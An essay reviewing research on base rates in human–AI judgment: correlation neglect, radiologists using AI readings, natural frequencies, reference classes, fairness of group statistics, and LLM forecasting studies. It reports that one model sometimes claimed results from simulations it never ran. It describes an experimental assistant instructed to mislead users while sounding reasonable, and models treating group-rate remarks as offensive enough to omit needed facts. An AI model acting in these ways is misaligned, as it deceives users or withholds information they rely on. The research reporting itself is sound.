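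*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the value of a second opinion depends on its independence. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI use different evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI uses the same evidence as the doctor and always agrees with her, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent in that case will wrongly put the probability at 83.1%.

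The shared item can be the base rate itself. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) describes a patient, Jane, who has to combine doctors' opinions about a disease that affects 15% of people. Suppose two doctors run separate tests, each right 80% of the time, and both tests are positive. Each doctor correctly tells her she has a 41% chance of having the disease. If Jane multiplies the odds from the two opinions, she gets 33%, because she has counted the 15% twice. That is lower than either opinion, although two positive tests should worry her more than one. Dividing by the prior odds once removes the extra copy and gives the correct 74%.

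To do this, Jane has to know the prevalence and that both doctors used it. The paper gives each expert a number between 0 and 1 for how far they take the base rate into account. If Jane doesn't know that number, she can't tell how much of the base rate to take out. Someone using an AI's probability has the same problem.

Amin and colleagues also work out when correlation neglect makes an informative AI harmful. In their model, many small pieces of evidence bear on some unknown quantity. The person has some of the pieces, and the AI's estimate averages a set of its own. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but assumes that they share nothing. Write τ₀ for the strength of the person's prior knowledge, τ_H for the strength of her evidence and τ_A for the strength of the AI's. Her average squared error is then

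$$\text{alone: } \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H} \qquad\qquad \text{with the AI: } \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}, \quad T = \tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

The term 1/T is the error she would have if the sources really were independent, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two errors and simplifying shows that the AI helps her only if

$$\tau_A > (2\lambda - 1)(\tau_0 + \tau_H)$$

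If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, the right-hand side is negative, so the AI always helps. If more than half overlaps, a weak AI makes her predictions worse.

Suppose a doctor has eight equally informative pieces of evidence and prior knowledge worth another eight. The AI's estimate uses four pieces, three of which she already has. If the strength of eight pieces is set to 1, her average squared error is 0.500 alone, 0.520 if she uses the AI and counts the shared pieces twice, and 0.489 if she uses it and accounts for the overlap. Counting the three shared pieces twice hurts her accuracy more than the fourth piece improves it. If she kept double counting and three quarters of the AI's evidence was still shared, the AI would have to use more than eight pieces to help her.

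This theory assumes that people ignore overlap completely and get everything else right. Real people also give advice too little weight, which partly offsets this error. In follow-up work on yes-or-no decisions, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of someone who neglects overlap, and that trusting the AI too little may compensate. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and the task.

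### Radiologists who saw the same X-ray as the AI

There is good evidence that experts neglect the overlap between an AI's information and their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. For some cases, the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

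The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source, using the same kind of equation that gives the prior weight. Radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26, where 1 means full use. In the best-fitting of the three models the researchers compared, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

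An invented example shows how these habits can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. After looking at an X-ray, a radiologist estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, and the AI estimates 30%. Taking the base rate out of the AI's estimate (dividing odds of 3:7 by 1:9) leaves a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 in favour of the condition. If this were independent evidence, she should raise her estimate to 79%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than hers, so she should probably lower her own. With the weights from the study, she would raise it to about 59%. Telling her to trust the AI more, without mentioning that both estimates use the same image, would push her further toward 79%.

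The real radiologists behaved somewhat like this. When the AI reported a probability between 20% and 60%, their average estimates rose, although correct use of the AI's information would have lowered them.

A radiologist who counted the base rate twice, by multiplying her own odds by the AI's 3:7, would have lowered her estimate from 50% to 30%. Double counting should therefore pull estimates down when the AI reports less than 50%. The rise in the 20% to 40% range is evidence against it, but only mild evidence, because a radiologist who started at 10% and averaged her opinion with the AI's would also have raised her estimate. The models the researchers compared all take a prior out of the AI's number, so the comparison didn't directly test for double counting.

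Double counting evidence thus has better support than double counting the base rate. Because most people give base rates little weight, they probably more often leave the base rate out when an AI's number needs to be combined with it than count it twice. Counting the base rate twice is a risk mainly for people who know about base rates or whom an advisor has just reminded of one.

### What the answer should say about its number

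The advisor should make any correction for the base rate itself. Few people can combine a base rate with a test result, and fewer will know that a classifier's 89% came from a training set in which half the cases had the disease. If nobody knows how common the disease is where the user lives, the advisor shouldn't call 89% the probability of cancer. It can give the strength of the evidence, "this result is 8 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it", and explain that the probability also depends on how common the disease is, which it doesn't know.

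When it does give a probability, it should say which base rate and which case details the number includes. For the woman with the mammogram, this might read:

> The probability that you have breast cancer is about 7.5%. This already accounts for your positive mammogram and for how common breast cancer is among the women screened (about 1%), so you don't need to lower it further to allow for the disease being rare. It doesn't account for your family history or any symptoms, which could change it.

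Listing the AI's inputs may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output and made them pass a comprehension test, but the radiologists still treated its evidence as independent of their own. That is why the instruction not to lower the number is included, though none of these experiments tested a sentence like it.

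The risk of double counting also matters when choosing the order. In the conclusion-first answer, the woman reads "about 7.5%" and then "of every 1,000 women who have this screening, about 10 have breast cancer." She could easily take the second figure as a reason to revise the first. If the base rate comes first, it reads more naturally as something the advisor used to reach 7.5%. An advisor that opens with its conclusion can get much the same effect by introducing the base rate with "this already includes".

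## Which base rate should be given, and in what form?

Telling the woman that her 7.5% already includes a base rate of "about 1%" helps only if she understands the 1% and it is the right base rate for her. The advisor's wording affects whether she understands it, and whether it is the right one depends on which group of women the advisor compares her with.

### Percentages, counts and pictures

Solving the mammogram problem in percentages takes several multiplications and a division. With natural frequencies, which are counts of people, the reader only has to add the 8 women with cancer who test positive to the 99 without it who do, and compare the 8 with the total. Both counts come from the same 1,000 women, so they already reflect the base rate, and the reader can get the right answer without remembering that 10 of the 1,000 have cancer.

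Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested this in 1995 with 60 students at the University of Salzburg, who solved 15 problems of this kind. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of answers right with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Physicians did no better than the students when given natural frequencies, with 46% answering correctly (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage 1999).

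Later studies found lower scores. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, described a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, covering 30 papers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, give the average share of correct answers from the version published in 2017:

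| | Text only | With a visual aid |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 4% | 26% |
| Natural frequencies | 24% | 47% |

Adding a picture to percentages helped about as much as switching to counts. With both, more than half of people still got the answer wrong.

One common picture is an icon array, a grid of small figures with some shaded. For the mammogram, it might show 1,000 women, with the 107 who test positive in one block and the 8 of them who have cancer shaded. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, describes mixed results for pictures in general. One reason may be that some pictures don't show which group is part of which. Fenwick and colleagues cite two experiments in which more realistic icons made no difference, and pictures helped only when they clarified a relationship that the text had obscured. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 paper on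 explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends icon arrays partly because they help people with very weak number skills.

Many people fail even when they are given counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants turned the counts back into percentages and then got stuck on the harder calculation. They attribute this to German schools, which teach statistics with probabilities.

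Wording also affects whether people can use the numbers. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, gave 4,909 adults problems about medical screening. With earlier researchers' wording, only 1% to 4% solved the versions with counts, hardly more than solved the versions with percentages. The researchers then tied each number more closely to its group and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a hint to add the two numbers. This raised the share to between 10% and 28%. In one experiment, 87% of the same participants solved a plain arithmetic problem, so most could probably do the sums once they knew which ones to do.

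The share of exactly right answers can make counts look less useful than they are. In the first of these experiments, 1% of people had a form of diabetes, and a positive test raised the probability to 1.9%. The median error was 53 percentage points with percentages and 1.2 points with counts in the old wording, even though only 1% of participants given those counts were exactly right. About a third of them had written down the base rate, which was nearly the answer because the test was so weak. Doing the same in the mammogram problem would produce a larger error, since the base rate is 1% and the answer is 7.5%. Counts helped less in other experiments. In the last one, they reduced the median error from 47 points to 28.

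### Words and causes

Calling the disease "rare" without giving a number is probably the worst option. Medicine leaflets in the European Union describe a side effect as "common" if it affects between 1 and 10 people in every 100. On that scale, breast cancer is "common" among the women screened, but most readers would not call 1% common. In von Felten and colleagues' study, participants often chose dengue even after reading that it was "very rare".

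There is a better case for explaining causes. Bar-Hillel's participants used the base rate when it seemed to describe what caused a motor to break down. Fenwick and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Krynski and Tenenbaum explained the cause of false positives rather than the base rate. Telling people that harmless cysts can produce a positive mammogram raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 42%. Later results were weaker. When Sirota and colleagues added a similar explanation about harmless gene variants, 3.5% of people answered correctly, compared with 1.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

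The advisor might as well mention the cysts, since the sentence is short and true, and it answers a question the woman is likely to have. But it can't do much to make the base rate itself causal. The share of other women who have breast cancer doesn't cause her to have it, and wording that suggests otherwise would mislead her.

### Does form matter more than order?

The largest effect comes from doing the calculation for the reader. Brose, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, showed 109 people videos of a doctor explaining test results. In one version, the doctor said how many of 1,000 patients had thyroid cancer, how many of those had a suspicious scan, and how many healthy patients also had one. In the other, the doctor said that 130 patients had a suspicious scan and 20 of them had cancer. Participants then had to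 say how many patients with a suspicious scan had cancer.

Only 10% of participants were right when they had to work out the answer themselves, compared with 72% when the doctor had told them it. A diagram raised the first figure to 37% but lowered the second to 61%, perhaps because it gave people more numbers to confuse with the right one. Although the participants were young and well educated, more than a quarter couldn't repeat an answer they had just heard.

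These differences are much larger than most of the order effects described earlier. For example, the average estimates of physicians judging a urinary infection ended eight points apart depending on which evidence came last. The comparison is rough, because the figures from the videos are shares of people who were right, not average estimates. None of these experiments varied form and order together. Still, a designer with time to fix only one of the two should probably fix the form.

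The form also largely determines whether the base rate comes first. Counts that start from 1,000 women have to begin with the base rate, because readers can't understand "8 of those 10 test positive" until they know who the 10 are. The statement "Of every 107 women who test positive, 8 have breast cancer" begins with the test result and omits the base rate.

A woman who can repeat "8 of 107" has the right answer for herself, but she can't see from it how her risk depends on the base rate or that the test has raised it. An advisor could give her both numbers on the same scale: "Before the test, about 1 in 100 women like you would have breast cancer. Among those who test positive, about 7 or 8 in 100 have it." Nobody seems to have tested this wording, but it requires no arithmetic and shows that her risk is still low but several times higher than before the test.

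### One woman, three base rates

*Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends the phrase "X out of 100 people like you" and points out that natural frequencies specify a reference class. Phrases such as "women like you" do so only if the advisor says what "like you" means.

Suppose the woman is 44 and her mother had breast cancer. She belongs to at least three groups, and each has its own base rate. (The numbers are invented, and the test is the same each time, with a likelihood ratio of 8.)

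| Group | Base rate | Probability after the positive result |
|---|---|---|
| All women screened | 1% | 7.5% |
| Women screened in their forties | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Women screened in their forties whose mother or sister had breast cancer | 2% | 14% |

All three base rates are true, but the answer changes by a factor of more than three depending on which one is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Bayes' rule doesn't solve it, because the rule takes the prior as given.

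A more specific group can give a worse base rate because it contains fewer people. If the 2% comes from 4 cancers among 200 women, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, and the woman's probability of cancer anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Narrowing the group to women who, like her, have never had children and live in Leeds may leave no cancers to count. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify how reliable the statistics must be, and two careful advisors could disagree about that.

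The choice of group also determines what counts as a case detail. The advisor can start from the 0.5% rate for women in their forties and treat the mother's cancer as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4. Or it can start from the 2% group, which already accounts for the mother's cancer. Both methods give 14%. But if the advisor starts from 2% and the woman then raises her estimate because of her mother's cancer, she counts it twice.

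AI tools can completely hide the choice of reference class. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues built a prototype for intensive-care doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a doctor selects a treatment plan, the tool shows how often doctors chose that plan for similar patients. This base rate depends on how the software defines "similar", and a busy doctor has little chance to check the definition.

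The advisor can't remove the problem, but it can show the woman where the number came from. It can name the group and give the source and date, and where plausible groups disagree, it can give a range. For this woman:

> Among women in their forties at this clinic in 2025, about 5 in 1,000 had breast cancer. For those whose mother or sister had it, the figure was about 20 in 1,000, but that comes from only 200 women. Given your positive result, your chance of having breast cancer is probably between 4% and 14%. I recommend follow-up tests even if your chance is only 4%.

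Above all, the advisor should tell a patient whether the decision is the same for every group she could be placed in, because if it is, she doesn't need to know which group is right. If the decision differs, the advisor should say so and name the missing fact that would settle it. Giving a range of base rates can mislead, since an anxious patient may take the top number and a hopeful one the bottom. Listing every group she belongs to would be worse. If the clinic has good data on women with a family history, the advisor should use that instead of a range.

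### When the base rate should come late, or not at all

Sometimes the case details settle the question. Suppose the woman has a biopsy that finds cancer. If that finding is 10,000 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, all three base rates in the table lead to a probability above 99.7%. Opening with "only 1 in 100 women screened has breast cancer" would then be cruel and useless. An advisor can check for this by calculating the probability with the lowest and highest plausible base rates. If the results barely differ, the advisor can mention the base rate briefly at the end or leave it out.

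A base rate can also describe the wrong people. The 1% applies to women who came for routine screening, and the rate is higher for a woman who booked her mammogram because she had found a lump. An advisor that knows the right rate can use it instead. If it doesn't know the rate, it should leave the 1% out, because a precise number from the wrong group will probably influence her more than an admission that the rate is unknown.

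Even when records cover the right people, they can miscount the outcome. Suppose that in each of two districts, 20 of every 100 people released from prison commit another crime within a year. Police in the first district arrest 16 of those 20, and police in the second arrest 8. An advisor that quotes the arrest records to a judge will make people from the first district seem twice as dangerous, when the only difference is in the policing. Nobody can correct the rate without knowing how many offenders the police missed, and the records don't contain that number. The sepsis tool has a milder version of this problem, since its rate counts what doctors chose rather than what worked. An advisor should at least say what the rate counts, which here is "arrested again" and not "reoffended". If the judge is likely to confuse the two anyway, the advisor should leave the rate out.

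### Judging people by their group

Some people object to using group statistics even when the records are accurate. They argue that if a man and a woman have done the same thing, it is unfair to draw different conclusions about them because of what other men and women do.

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Nurses carry out some minor surgery and most doctors are men, so by Bayes' rule the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. Of 199 participants, 93% said the two were equally likely. Participants then read that "Person X" thought the man was more likely, and they rated this statement as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent, averaging 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another experiment, participants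 could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave an average of 10 cents if Person X had called the two equally likely and 4 cents if Person X had favoured the man.

But people's own estimates differed for men and women. Another 896 people imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Before learning anything else, they put the chance that the man was the doctor at about 69%. Those who then learned that the man had performed surgery put the chance that he was the doctor at 86%, while those who learned that the woman had performed surgery put the chance that she was the doctor at 78%. In a final experiment, the same people rated Person X's judgment about doctors and made their own estimates about pilots. Even those who gave Person X the lowest possible ratings put the chance of being the pilot at 92% for a man who had spoken to air traffic control and 81% for a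 woman who had.

In Cao and colleagues' study, participants used the base rate but gave it too little weight, whether from ordinary neglect or from a sense of fairness. Bayes' rule, applied to their own figures for how common surgery is among doctors and nurses, gives 88% for the man and 72% for the woman, a gap of about 15 points. Participants' judgments differed by only 8 points. The estimates therefore don't quite support the paper's conclusion that people judge like good Bayesians and condemn others for doing the same.

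The condemnation may also be reasonable. Cao and colleagues suggest that participants were applying a base rate to Person X, since someone who volunteers this remark may be more likely to be a sexist than a statistician. The condemnation also depended on the job, with ratings of Person X close to neutral when the professions were butcher, firefighter and construction worker. An advisor that opens with a group statistic could be condemned in the same way, and users who think it prejudiced may discount everything else it tells them.

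The models behind AI advisors react similarly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. Like people, the models initially rated the man as more likely to be the doctor or pilot, and they raised their estimates after learning what the person had done. They then judged Person X more harshly than people had, with a typical rating of 2 out of 7 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Both models also judged Person X harshly in the cases about butchers, firefighters and construction workers.

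"Hypocrisy" seems the wrong word for this, because the models' low accuracy ratings fit their own premises. In at least 99% of trials, they estimated that no nurses perform surgery. That is false, but if it were true, anyone who had performed surgery would be a doctor, the base rate would be irrelevant, and Person X would be wrong. The result is still worrying, because a model that treats any remark about group rates as offensive may leave out the ones a user needs.

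The moral objection is serious when one person is making a decision about another. By the participants' own starting estimates, the woman would need evidence about five times as strong as the man's before an observer was equally sure that she was the doctor. If employers reason like this, fewer women get the chance to prove themselves, and the base rate that justified the reasoning does not change. An accurate base rate is not always a legal defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles employer could not make women pay more than men into its pension fund, even though women live longer on average.

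But leaving out a relevant rate also harms people. An advisor that ignored age and family history would tell the 44-year-old whose mother had breast cancer that her risk was 7.5% when the best estimate was 14%. An advisor that ignored sex would give a man and a woman with the same lump the same probability, although breast cancer is roughly a hundred times as common in women. Such a policy harms people in high-risk groups most. Readers may also use a base rate when the advisor doesn't give one. Cao and colleagues gave their participants no statistics about doctors, and most of them supplied their own guesses, which were close to the truth. Where a stereotype exaggerates a real difference, however, stating the actual rate could make judgments fairer.

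It seems reasonable to treat a patient asking about herself differently from a recruiter asking about an applicant. The patient benefits from an accurate answer, so the advisor should use whatever group statistics improve it and say which ones it used. The applicant can be harmed by the recruiter's statistics and can't correct them, so the advisor should leave out rates by sex or race and use rates based on what applicants have done, such as how often people with a given work-test score go on to do the job well.

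An AI advisor can also suggest collecting better evidence, which makes the person's group matter less. Before they knew anything else, participants gave the man a probability of 69% and the woman 30%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 would raise these to 85% and 51%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise them to 99.5% and 97.7%.

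## Do AI models use base rates well, and do their users judge better for it?

To answer the woman with the mammogram, a chat assistant has to recall how common breast cancer is among women like her and combine that rate correctly with her test result. A language model writes its answer in sequence, so it might reach a better conclusion if it writes down the base rate first, but the evidence for this is weak. Current models do the arithmetic well when they can reason before answering. People who use them make better estimates, but base rates may have little to do with the improvement.

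### Telling a model to start from the base rate

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 forecasting prompts. It used 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, such as whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy that year, and four models whose training data ended months earlier. The plainest prompt just asked for a probability. Another, named "Base Rate First", applied the outside view by also asking how often similar events had happened in the past and telling the model to start from that figure and adjust it for the case at hand.

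The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

"Base Rate First" improved the score by 0.011 compared with the plain prompt, about as much as lowering a forecast from 46% to 45% for an event that doesn't happen. The gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had compared. In a simpler analysis, the gain was 0.016 and remained significant after correction, but that analysis treated nearly 400 forecasts as independent when they covered only 100 questions.

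A different prompt, which didn't mention order, asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. It improved the score by 0.014. Any benefit may therefore come from thinking about similar cases, whatever the order. In a follow-up with six models, combining "Base Rate First" with an instruction to reason step by step did no better than the plain prompt.

Asking for Bayesian reasoning made the score significantly worse, by 0.030. That prompt told the model to start with a prior and produce a new posterior after each piece of information. The researchers suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning behind it.

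The models may also have counted the same evidence more than once, as the radiologists did when they combined the AI's reading of an X-ray with their own. For example, a model that starts at 50% and treats three reasons from one news story as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, will reach 89% when it should stop at 67%. Consistent with this explanation, forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50% under the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13 under the plain prompt. But forecasts under the step-by-step prompt were almost as far from 50%, at 17 points, and no less accurate, so distance from 50% can't be the problem by itself.

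The test has some weaknesses as evidence about base rates. Many questions asked whether a statistic, such as the temperature at a French airport, would be higher on one date than on another. The base rate for such questions is often close to 50%, so knowing it helps little. The prompt also told the models to format their answer as "Forecast: X%", and a model that replied with only the number never wrote down a base rate that could have shaped its forecast. The models were also poor forecasters, with average scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

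Much stronger systems don't show a clear benefit either. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, surveyed people who had built bots for its spring 2026 tournament. Among 41 bots, those whose makers said they estimated base rates explicitly and rigorously did no better than the others (a correlation of 0.02). Checking similar questions or prediction markets had a correlation of 0.34 with the score, but with 33 features tested, this could be chance. The survey relied on the makers' descriptions of their own methods, and a bot without a base-rate step may run on a model that looks for base rates anyway.

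### When the model is given the numbers

The most recent study of models' updating, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), is more encouraging. In it, a model has to identify a protein in an invented world with eight made-up classes of protein and six experiments. The model receives the prior probability of each class and the rules that link classes to experimental results. It then sees the results one at a time and gives a new probability for each class after each one. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could compare these probabilities with exact answers from Bayes' rule.

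Five models that had to answer without reasoning first ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the right protein but were too sure or not sure enough.

When three of the newer models were allowed to reason before answering, their probabilities became almost exact, regardless of how many experiments had come before. The remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. A harder version of the task had no exact formula and needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answer on this version when it could run code, but when it couldn't, it sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run.

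So a current reasoning model should have no trouble getting from a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 8 to a probability of 7.5%, the kind of calculation most people got wrong in the cab experiments. But in the protein task, the researchers gave the models the correct prior. The woman with the mammogram doesn't supply one, so the advisor has to choose a reference class, and the task doesn't test that choice.

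A model can also undermine a good base rate by being too certain about something else. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how the wording of evidence changes models' probabilities, cites a finding that reasoning models rarely give mid-range probabilities and lean toward 0% and 100%. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a prior of exactly 0% or 100%. A likelihood of zero also rules out a hypothesis whatever its base rate, and the older models that Vitali and Banaji tested had this problem with their assumption about nurses and surgery.

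Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities agree with one another. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, the two add up to more than 100%, and anyone who bought bets on both at those odds would be sure to lose money. When the researchers asked about related events in separate chats, almost every combination of model and probability rule they tested produced violations more than half the time. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for a smaller open model, Gemma 4.

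This is a modest argument for putting the base rate and the conclusion in the same answer, wherever the base rate appears. A model's numbers seem more consistent with each other when it has all of them available. But the model may fit the base rate to a bad conclusion. If the advisor first told the woman that her probability of breast cancer was 80%, the base rate consistent with that figure would be 33%. An alert reader might notice that this is far too high for women at a routine screening.

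### Models and the order of evidence

People give different answers when the same facts are presented in a different order, and so do some models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one passage that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, who had judged the same cases in an earlier study.

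Some trials included only a final rating, while others also included one halfway through. The table shows how much higher the final rating was, on average, when the incriminating passage came last.

| | One rating at the end | Extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

All of them gave more weight to whatever came last. GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less so. The researchers also told the models to act as a legal expert, reason carefully, or be ready to justify the rating. For GPT-4o, only the instruction to reason carefully clearly reduced the gap, by about 0.3 points, and no instruction removed it.

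The researchers deliberately had the models reply with only a number, without writing out any reasoning. The gap might be smaller for a model that works through the evidence first, given how much reasoning helped in the protein task. The experiment varied the order of the evidence but gave no base rate, so it doesn't show whether a model uses a base rate more when the user mentions it last.

In this study, giving a rating halfway through made the final judgment depend more on the order of the information. This matters for long chats in which an advisor updates its probability after each new symptom. The advisor could avoid the problem by recalculating from the base rate and all the details each time, instead of adjusting its previous number.

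### How accurate AI forecasts are now

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the prompt study. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported on the benchmark that supplied the 100 questions. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

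An average bot is still well behind the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse per question, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

A forecaster who routinely ignored base rates would probably not reach this level, so the best systems must use them fairly well, at least for the kinds of events that people forecast in tournaments. But the score also reflects research and judgment about the news, and it doesn't measure how much each contributes. An accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, which an advisor needs because it has to leave a person with the right belief, while a tournament bot only submits a number.

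### An assistant that ignored base rates

The closest direct test with users is an earlier experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author also led the prompt study. The researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation. Participants could chat with an AI assistant while they worked.

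Two of the three groups had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo. One version began each forecast by finding similar past events, took its first estimate from their base rates, then adjusted it for the case and gave a range of uncertainty. The other had instructions to ignore base rates and past trends, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and hide all this by sounding reasonable. The control group had a much weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

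The table gives the average error, measured so that 1 is the typical spread of answers in the control group.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Told to start from base rates | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Told to ignore base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 |

On all six questions, the assistant that used base rates reduced error by 24% and the one that ignored them reduced it by 28%. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction.

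One question explains much of this. It asked for the Bitcoin network's hash rate (its total computing power) in units that put the answer in the hundreds of millions. Many people in the other two groups answered far too low, and some may have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The assistant that ignored base rates pushed its group's median answer about 100,000 times higher, which happened to be less wrong.

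Without that question, the assistant that used base rates reduced error by 41%, significantly more than the 29% for the one that ignored them. Dropping the question is reasonable, but the researchers decided to do it after seeing the data, and they say the result needs replication.

Even so, people did surprisingly well with an assistant designed to mislead them. When the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, its answer was too high on every question, by 46% for the flights and 471% for the migrants. Yet its users had the smallest errors of any group on the flights question. Most people don't know whether thousands or hundreds of thousands of flights operate on a given day, so even a figure that is 46% too high helps them avoid the wildest guesses. The data support this explanation, since most of that group's advantage came from having fewer extreme errors. The researchers also suggest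 that talking through a forecast with a model that would discuss numbers made people think harder.

Researchers often take the median of a group's forecasts because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Without the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the assistant that used base rates and 0.28 with the one that ignored them. People using the assistant that ignored base rates made better individual forecasts than the control group, but their median was worse, presumably because the assistant pushed them all the same way. With the Bitcoin question included, however, their median was the most accurate. For an advisor with millions of users, the effect on combined forecasts may matter more than the effect on individual ones.

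The experiment doesn't show how people would have done without help, because the control group also had a chatbot. It also doesn't show the effect of presenting base rates first. The two main assistants differed in their confidence, honesty and use of counterevidence as well as in their use of base rates. The instruction to begin with reference classes applied to how the assistant worked out its forecast, and participants could ask for whatever they liked, so nobody controlled what they read first. The questions also asked for quantities rather than probabilities, so there is no prior weight to calculate.

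Schoenegger and colleagues warned that the benefit of combining people with AI might be temporary. In their account, people could still improve on chess computers for about ten years after 1994, until the computers became too strong. The best forecasting bots are now about level with professionals, so an ordinary user who adjusts a good bot's forecast will probably make it less accurate on average. The base rate would mainly help such a user understand the forecast or notice that the bot has used the wrong group.

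### One bad trip against two base rates

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a UK government unit, ran a larger experiment on AI and everyday biases. Its report, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. None of the scenarios explicitly tests base-rate neglect, but one comes close.

Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. A reliable app reported that 15% of drivers who took the express route arrived late, compared with 11% on the industrial route. In the scenario, they took the industrial route. Half then read that the trip went smoothly, and the other half read that they got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed the flight. Participants were then asked which route they would take next time.

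The two percentages are base rates, and the trip is a single case. If the app's 11% came from 1,000 trips, one more late arrival would raise it to 11.1%, so the industrial route would still be better. Yet people without AI chose the express route more often after the bad trip than after the good one, by 32 percentage points.

The other participants had one of three versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap shrank to 10 points among people who had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. It was about 26 points among people who could choose whether to consult it, and about 25 among people whose chatbot asked reflective questions and withheld answers. Neither of the last two figures differed reliably from the result without AI.

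This suggests that the advice helped when people saw it and it told them what to do, much as the doctor videos worked best when they gave the answer. The result also fits the idea that a base rate has more influence when it comes after the case details. Everyone read the percentages before reading about the trip, and the chatbot's advice came after both. But the experiment didn't vary this order, and good advice might have worked in any position.

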